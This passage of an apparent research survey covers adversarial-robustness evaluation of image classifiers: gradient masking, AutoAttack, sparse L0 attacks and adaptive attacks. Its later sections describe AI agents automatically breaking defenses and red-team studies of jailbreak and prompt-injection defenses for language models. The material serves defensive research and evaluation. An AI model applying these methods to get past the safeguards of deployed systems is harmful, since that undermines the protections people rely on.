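The failure they studied comes from cross-entropy, the standard training error, whose derivative with respect to the logits is the P − Y given earlier. If a network gives an image logits of 10, 4 and 2, with the correct class first, the three entries of P − Y are about −0.0028, 0.0025 and 0.0003, small but usable. If the logits are multiplied by 100, the correct class leads by 600 and 800, and in 32-bit arithmetic all three entries become zero, which makes the gradient zero too.

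The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR), which Croce and Hein proposed as an alternative to the margin loss, avoids this. In the example it is −6/8, or −0.75, where 8 is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. After the multiplication it is −600/800, so its value is unchanged, and so is its gradient.

The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second-highest would leave the loss with no gradient while the network is right. The correct class's lead is then the gap between the top two logits, and dividing that gap by itself always gives −1. With the third-highest logit, the ratio varies between −1 and 0 while the label is correct and becomes positive only when the label is wrong. The targeted version would have a similar problem when the target class has the third-highest logit, so it uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits instead.

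On some networks, the loss function an attack uses can greatly change the measured accuracy. One CIFAR-10 defense had 93.52% accuracy on clean images and a reported 31.4% under attack. Its accuracy was 89.48% under an attack using cross-entropy, but 0.49% under an untargeted attack using the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss with five random starts.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined four attacks into a standard test called AutoAttack, which the tester doesn't have to tune. Two of the four are versions of projected gradient descent, one with cross-entropy and the other with targeted DLR. Both adjust their own step size, because a badly chosen one can also make an attack fail. They begin with large steps and halve the step size when fewer than three-quarters of recent steps have improved the loss, or when the best result has stopped improving. They then resume from the best image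 so far. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary. It uses derivatives of the logits, so a saturated softmax doesn't affect it.

The fourth, Square Attack, uses no derivatives at all. It makes random changes within the allowed distance and keeps those that improve the class scores in the attacker's favor, for up to 5,000 queries. This builds the comparison between black-box and white-box attacks into the test itself. Results on a different CIFAR-10 defense show why that matters:

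| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 79.28% |
| FAB | 79.28% |
| Gradient descent, cross-entropy | 39.99% |
| Gradient descent, targeted DLR | 32.34% |
| Square Attack | 20.44% |
| All four combined | 18.50% |

The combined figure is the lowest because AutoAttack counts an image as fooled if any of the four attacks fools it. Square Attack was also the best single attack, or tied for best, on all nine MNIST networks in the study. On other networks, it finished as much as 70 percentage points behind the best attack. The largest gap was 89 points for the cross-entropy attack and under 12 for the targeted DLR attack.

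(On a distilled network, a tester would need to give Square Attack the logits, not the rounded probabilities.)

AutoAttack found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of them and more than 30 for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the original figure, which came from an attack that used 180 restarts and far more computation. AutoAttack needed no adaptation for any of these defenses, but it did need some changes for randomized ones, such as averaging 20 gradients at each step.

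Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test of a defense, not a conclusive one. It is still a standard reference. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), for example, cites it as the response to the kind of misleading evaluations that Athalye and colleagues exposed.

### Recent checks and their blind spots

Numerical errors still spoil attacks, even on undefended networks. The classifiers in *Busting the Paper Ballot* sort ballot marks into two classes and often give one of them a probability of exactly 1. Some had zero gradients after ordinary training. On another, a strong attack did not improve steadily as the allowed change grew, which is close to the fifth warning sign. The researchers used a modified DLR loss because the standard version needs a third logit, which a two-class network doesn't have.

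In 2025, Yu and colleagues returned to scaling. They analyzed rounding errors in targeted and untargeted attacks, before and after the attacks succeed, and derived a scaling factor that keeps the errors small. The resulting loss beat cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Carlini and Wagner had similarly divided the logits in July 2016, but their divisor came from the training temperature instead of an analysis of the arithmetic.

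Some researchers now test for masking when they propose a defense. *DRIFT* (2025), which defends image classifiers by filtering their inputs, reports two checks. One is the size of the loss gradient, which had a median of 1.67 and so had neither vanished nor exploded. The other compares the computed slope in a random direction v with the slope found by moving the image slightly both ways:

$$v^\top \nabla_x L \quad \text{against} \quad \frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}$$

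The researchers used ten directions per image and step sizes η from 0.0001 to 0.01, and the two slopes nearly always agreed closely.

The slope comparison is good at catching shattered gradients, where the computed derivative is wrong. A distilled network would pass it, because at a saturated image the computed slope is zero and the loss doesn't change when the image moves a little, so the measured slope is also zero. Only the check on gradient size would catch the problem. Both checks also test only the immediate surroundings of an image. The largest step in *DRIFT* was an L2 distance of 0.01, whereas Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack moved ImageNet pictures by 0.96 on average.

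*Keep It Real* (2025) uses a simpler test on defenses that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. It replaces one defense's gradient with random noise and repeats the attack. The attack worked about as well as before, which suggests that the real gradient carried little information and that the defense's apparent robustness came from gradient masking. The same test would have exposed the uninformative gradients that JSMA-F relied on against a distilled network, and a tester can run it without knowing why the gradient is bad.

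The same paper argues that if a network consistently fails when the attacker may make larger changes, its resistance to smaller ones is more likely to be genuine. This is weak evidence, because an attack can succeed with large changes and still miss most of the small ones that would fool the network, as the fast gradient sign method did on ordinary MNIST networks.

Testers can also infer too much from the absence of a warning sign. *Fluently Lying* (2026) found that white-box attacks strongly affected an object detector while transferred attacks did almost nothing, and took this as evidence against masking. The result does show that the gradients carried some information. But transferred attacks can also fail because the source network is too different from the target. The study also tried no query-based attacks and had not yet run the full AutoAttack suite.

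Newer defenses raise the same problem in new forms. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, describes defenses that clean images with a diffusion model, a generator that removes noise step by step. Attacks on these defenses had used incorrect gradients through those steps, and a later tool supplied the correct ones. The review also cites evidence that certain training settings can cause gradient masking in TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training. It concludes that no single procedure yet detects masking across deterministic, randomized, multimodal and agentic systems.

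## When does an attack's failure count as evidence?

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the same attack would probably have fooled a fragile network with the same defense. JSMA didn't meet this condition on distilled networks. It is also a heuristic, so even on ordinary networks it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change that fools them. A successful attack is easier to interpret, because the change it finds is an upper bound on the smallest change that fools the network.

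### Bounds from above and below

The upper bound depends on the attack. *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025) ran three optimization methods against one MNIST network, using 100 images. The methods changed about 29, 17 and 11 pixels on average. Testing with only the first method would therefore have made the network look more than twice as robust as testing with only the third.

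A failed attack gives no lower bound on a model's robustness. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Random testing can't show this. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who searches for failures may find one quickly.

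A failure can still change how likely it is that a network is robust. Suppose a network is either robust, in which case the attack always fails, or fragile, in which case it succeeds with probability s. After one failure,

$$\text{odds of robust} = \text{earlier odds} \times \frac{1}{1-s}$$

Here, s has to be JSMA's success rate on a fragile network that has the defense. Distilled networks turned out to be fragile, and JSMA succeeded on them 0.45% of the time at T = 100. With s = 0.0045, a failure raises the odds that the network is robust by less than half a percent. Hundreds of further failures add little, because they all have the same cause. Using JSMA's 95.89% success rate on the undefended MNIST network instead would wrongly multiply the odds by about 24 for a single failure.

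Certified bounds are mathematical proofs that no change below a certain size alters the network's label for a given image, so they hold against every attack, including ones not yet invented. The smallest change that actually alters the label lies between the certified distance and the smallest successful change that any attack has found. But the proofs cover only the images checked, and they usually require a network designed to make them possible. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues wrote that the best defenses without proofs often had estimated robustness orders of magnitude higher than certified defenses, and *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) still ranked certified defenses behind adversarial training. These comparisons are between a guaranteed minimum and an estimate that a better attack could reduce.

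### Advice to defenders

Carlini and Wagner ended their July 2016 paper with advice for anyone proposing a defense. Nobody can test a defense against every future attack, so they asked designers to look for an argument that existing attacks can't be adapted to defeat it. When an attack fails, the designer should find out why and then consider how an opponent would attack that specific defense.

The 2019 guide turned this advice into a method. Nicolas Papernot, who co-invented both JSMA and defensive distillation, helped write it, as did Carlini. It tells defenders to state exactly which attacker they mean to stop, assume that this attacker knows how the defense works, and then try as hard as possible to break the defense. Running existing attacks with their default settings is not enough, because their inventors tuned those settings on earlier networks.

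Several of the guide's checks would help a tester roughly estimate s. One is to build a deliberately breakable network and confirm that the attack breaks it. For distillation, this could have been an undefended network with its logits multiplied by 100. JSMA-F would have failed on that network too, even though it was known to be fragile. The guide still describes JSMA as useful "if applied correctly", but warns that it takes more care than running a gradient attack for many steps.

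The guide also requires an attack to stay within the kind and size of change that a defense claims to resist before it counts as breaking that defense. By that rule, Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack was the most direct refutation of the original distillation results, since on average it changed far fewer pixels than the original limit of 112. Their L2 and L-infinity attacks showed that the defense was also weak against kinds of change its inventors had not tested.

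Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defense could pass every item, and some of the strongest known defenses fail at least one.

### Thirteen defenses that had mostly tried

By 2020 nearly all new defenses came with adaptive tests, up from a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defenses they examined from leading machine learning conferences, cutting each one's accuracy well below its reported level. Twelve of the teams that designed the defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

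Almost all thirteen papers included adaptive tests, so the label "adaptive" does not guarantee a good test. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen shows why that fails, and it involves distillation. The defense gave each class a fixed point in an abstract space and labeled an image by the nearest point. When Tramèr and colleagues looked at its logits, they found the largest near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of a distilled network. They tried Carlini and Wagner's old repair, dividing the logits by a large constant, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack fell only from 24% to 18%. They then wrote an attack that moved the image directly toward a wrong class's point, and accuracy fell below 0.5%. (This defense's paper had no adaptive test.)

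Another of the thirteen defenses was built to resist L0 attacks. It compressed and rebuilt each image before classifying it, and its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change 55 pixels. That claim was implausible even before any attack, because earlier research had found that changing 25 pixels is enough to make people read a different digit. The designers had created adversarial examples using the network alone and then passed them through the compression step. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack on the compression step and network together. The median attack changed 14.8 pixels, compared with about 15 on an undefended network, so the defense added no measurable robustness.

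A third defense kept nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could change by half the range from black to white. An attacker with that allowance can turn any image into the same uniform gray. The network can give the gray image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its true accuracy under attack can't exceed 10%. The designers had taken the 40% figure as evidence that their defense was not masking gradients.

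### Cost and skill

Adaptive testing takes a lot of work, much of it preparation. For their 2018 survey, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long re-implementing defenses as evaluating the results. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found 211 suitable defense papers with published code, but could get only 46 running after a few hours' work on each.

Adaptive testing is also hard to standardize. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses and that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". If every defense needs its own attack, the results depend on who designs the attack, and accuracy figures from different teams aren't comparable. Teams also have a perverse incentive to test their own defenses half-heartedly, since a weaker attack lets them report higher accuracy.

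Evaluators can run a fixed suite such as AutoAttack as a minimum, which gives comparable figures, and then add an adaptive attack. Good attacks needn't be elaborate. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks used only well-known tools and were consistently simpler than the ones the defenders had tried. If the defenders release their code and trained network, a single skilled attacker can show that the defense fails, because anyone can check a successful adversarial example.

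These replies address the work an attack takes better than they address the dependence on skill. A successful attack is equally valid no matter who finds it, but the value of a failed attack still depends on how skilled the attacker was and how hard they tried. The thirteen cases suggest that a defense's designers are often poor judges of both.

### Testing L0 robustness now

Researchers who test L0 robustness now mostly use attacks that can change their minds about a pixel, whereas JSMA never undoes a choice.

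*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a random search that uses only the network's class scores, not its gradients. The search starts with a fixed number of changed pixels, repeatedly swaps some of them for others with random extreme colors, and keeps a swap only if it helps the attack. It still beat the white-box L0 attacks of its day.

The attack that Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, proposed does use gradients. It writes the change to the image as

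$$\delta = p \odot m$$

where p holds the new color changes and m is a mask with a 1 for each pixel the attack may alter and a 0 for the rest. The mask can't change gradually, so the attack gives every pixel a continuous score, adjusts the scores by gradient steps, and puts the k highest-scoring pixels in the mask. If it is still failing and the mask hasn't changed for three steps, it draws new random scores. Zhong and Liu combined this attack with Sparse-RS in a suite called sparse-AutoAttack, modeled on AutoAttack.

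Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, looked for the smallest number of changes instead of fixing the number in advance. They replaced the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has useful derivatives:

$$\sum_i \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}$$

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996 and a change of 0.01 counts as 0.09. The attack also resets the smallest changes to zero, and it resets more of them when the image already fools the network.

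*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared these attacks and introduced another, GRS. Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps only the swaps that help the attack, but it uses the gradient to choose which swaps to try. The table shows the percentage of images that each network still labeled correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack. The Sparse-PGD figures are for the better of two versions.

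| Network and pixel limit | Sparse-PGD | Sparse-RS | σ-zero | sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 5 pixels | 8.7% | 6.8% | 26.7% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, trained to resist L2 attacks, 20 pixels | 5.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on Sparse-PGD's examples, 20 pixels | 75.0% | 35.2% | 78.4% | 35.2% | 34.8% |
| ImageNet, trained to resist L-infinity attacks, 50 pixels | 30.5% | 40.3% | 37.2% | 28.4% | 26.4% |

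σ-zero's weak results here are surprising, because Cinà and colleagues had reported that it outperformed all its rivals, including Sparse-RS and Sparse-PGD. However, σ-zero minimizes the change instead of working within a fixed limit, and Cinà and colleagues counted each color value separately, while this comparison counts whole pixels.

The third row shows the same problem as defensive distillation, with newer attacks. A tester who used only Sparse-PGD would conclude that the network resists 20-pixel changes on three-quarters of images, but a random search that ignores the gradients cuts that to about a third. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. With a limit of ten pixels, a network trained in the same way kept 56.8% accuracy against the better version of Sparse-PGD and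 41.6% against the random search Sparse-RS.

The CIFAR-10 network in the third row has gradients, but they are misleading. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* measured the effect of changing each pixel and compared it with the gradient's prediction. On this network, the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to help the attack less than the others. Even on most ordinary and robust networks, the gradient predicted the sizes of the effects poorly.

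An attack can reduce the harm from misleading gradients by checking whether each change helped before keeping it. When GRS accepted every suggested swap without this check, it left between 11.5 and 29.2 percentage points more CIFAR-10 images correctly labeled. JSMA has no such check, so it would probably do badly on networks with misleading gradients as well as on those with vanishing ones.

The newest upper bounds are still falling. On the network in the third row, sparse-AutoAttack left 35.2% of images correctly labeled and GRS left 34.8%, but counting an image as fooled if either attack succeeded lowered the figure to 31.9%.

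Cinà and colleagues did not include JSMA among the 11 attacks they compared with σ-zero, and the 2026 comparison cites it only as history. Without a direct measurement of JSMA against the newer attacks, older figures allow only a rough comparison. With a limit of ten pixels, Sparse-RS left an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 0.1% accuracy. JSMA's averages for the easiest target on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks ranged from 15.5 to 42.2 changed color values, and ten pixels contain 30 color values. So JSMA may not be far behind on undefended networks, where its inventors showed that it worked.

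JSMA is still used in applied work, usually alongside other attacks. *NCCR* (2025), for example, tested a detector of adversarial examples with JSMA, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Mustafa, Khan and colleagues used JSMA as their only adversarial attack in *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025), but they used it to make training data for a system that detects intrusions at a water treatment plant. They tested the system on recorded attacks on the plant and reported 95% accuracy. That accuracy is weak evidence of robustness, because the JSMA samples were altered versions of records from the same test set, and 88% of that set was normal operation.

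*USAD* (2026), which proposes another detector, still relied on a single L0 attack, the newer Sparse-PGD, and reported near-perfect detection. Sparse-PGD is a much better attack than JSMA, but the results above show that it can miss most of the adversarial examples on some networks.

### Automated attackers

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether AI agents can break defenses. An agent receives a defense's code and 1,000 images and must alter the images within a set limit. It succeeds if the network's accuracy falls below half its normal level. The benchmark contains 51 implementations of defenses from research papers and 24 tidier versions written as exercises for students.

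In March 2025 the best agent broke 11 of the 51 real defenses. Most of its failures came early, and it got the code into a form that produced usable derivatives for only 22 defenses. In the conference version that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that several agents together broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. Attempts in the March study cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, far less than an expert's time. AI models have improved greatly since then, so these success rates probably understate what agents can do now.

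AI agents can also invent attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gave agents a library of existing attacks on language models and a fixed computing budget, and asked them to propose, program and test improvements. Their algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods. This weakens the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks can't be automated, though improving an attack over many scored attempts may be easier than finding the flaw in an unfamiliar defense.

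### Language-model defenses

Recent tests of language-model defenses have repeated the mistakes made in testing early image defenses. Most of these defenses address jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce harmful content, or prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 such defenses with automated attacks adapted to each one and with a competition for more than 500 people. The attacks succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those papers had typically used a fixed list of old attacks or a generic automated attack with little computing power. Nasr and colleagues judged this testing worse than that of image defenses a decade earlier.

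They found people more effective than automated attackers, but large-scale human testing is expensive and people's skill varies. They also argued that an attack's expense shouldn't reassure a defender much. If a day on a cluster of graphics processors can beat a defense, that defense is not secure in the way good encryption is.

Persistence alone makes a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) had language models attack AI agents in 21 scenarios. The attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time when only the first round counted, but between 7.9% and 16.8% over 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found about twice as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, at three times the cost. A test with one attacker and one round would have made almost any of these agents look safe.

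*AutoDojo* (2026) tries to make adaptive testing routine by automatically adapting its attacks to each defense. With equal budgets, it matched or beat four earlier adaptive attacks on all but one of the defenses tested. Against one defense, it succeeded 33.4% of the time, versus 5.7% for the best earlier attack, so even testing with an adaptive attack can badly overstate a defense's strength.

But no automatic attack works everywhere. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, reports that adaptive attacks never succeeded against it on two benchmarks. On a third benchmark, tried with one model, AutoDojo did little better than the original, non-adaptive attacks. The paper leaves that result out of its adaptive tests because the attack barely tested the defense, and says that a broader evaluation would need different attacks. Leaving out an uninformative failure was sensible, but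 reporting the figures as well would have let readers judge.

Testers can also report how much effort went into a failed attack. FAR.AI (2026), in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models. Two models broke for under $300 each. For the other two, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The successes on the first two models show that the testers' methods can work, which makes the failures more informative. But JSMA also worked on undefended networks, and the $14,000 figure would mean much less if the stronger models' safeguards blocked only the methods the testers tried.
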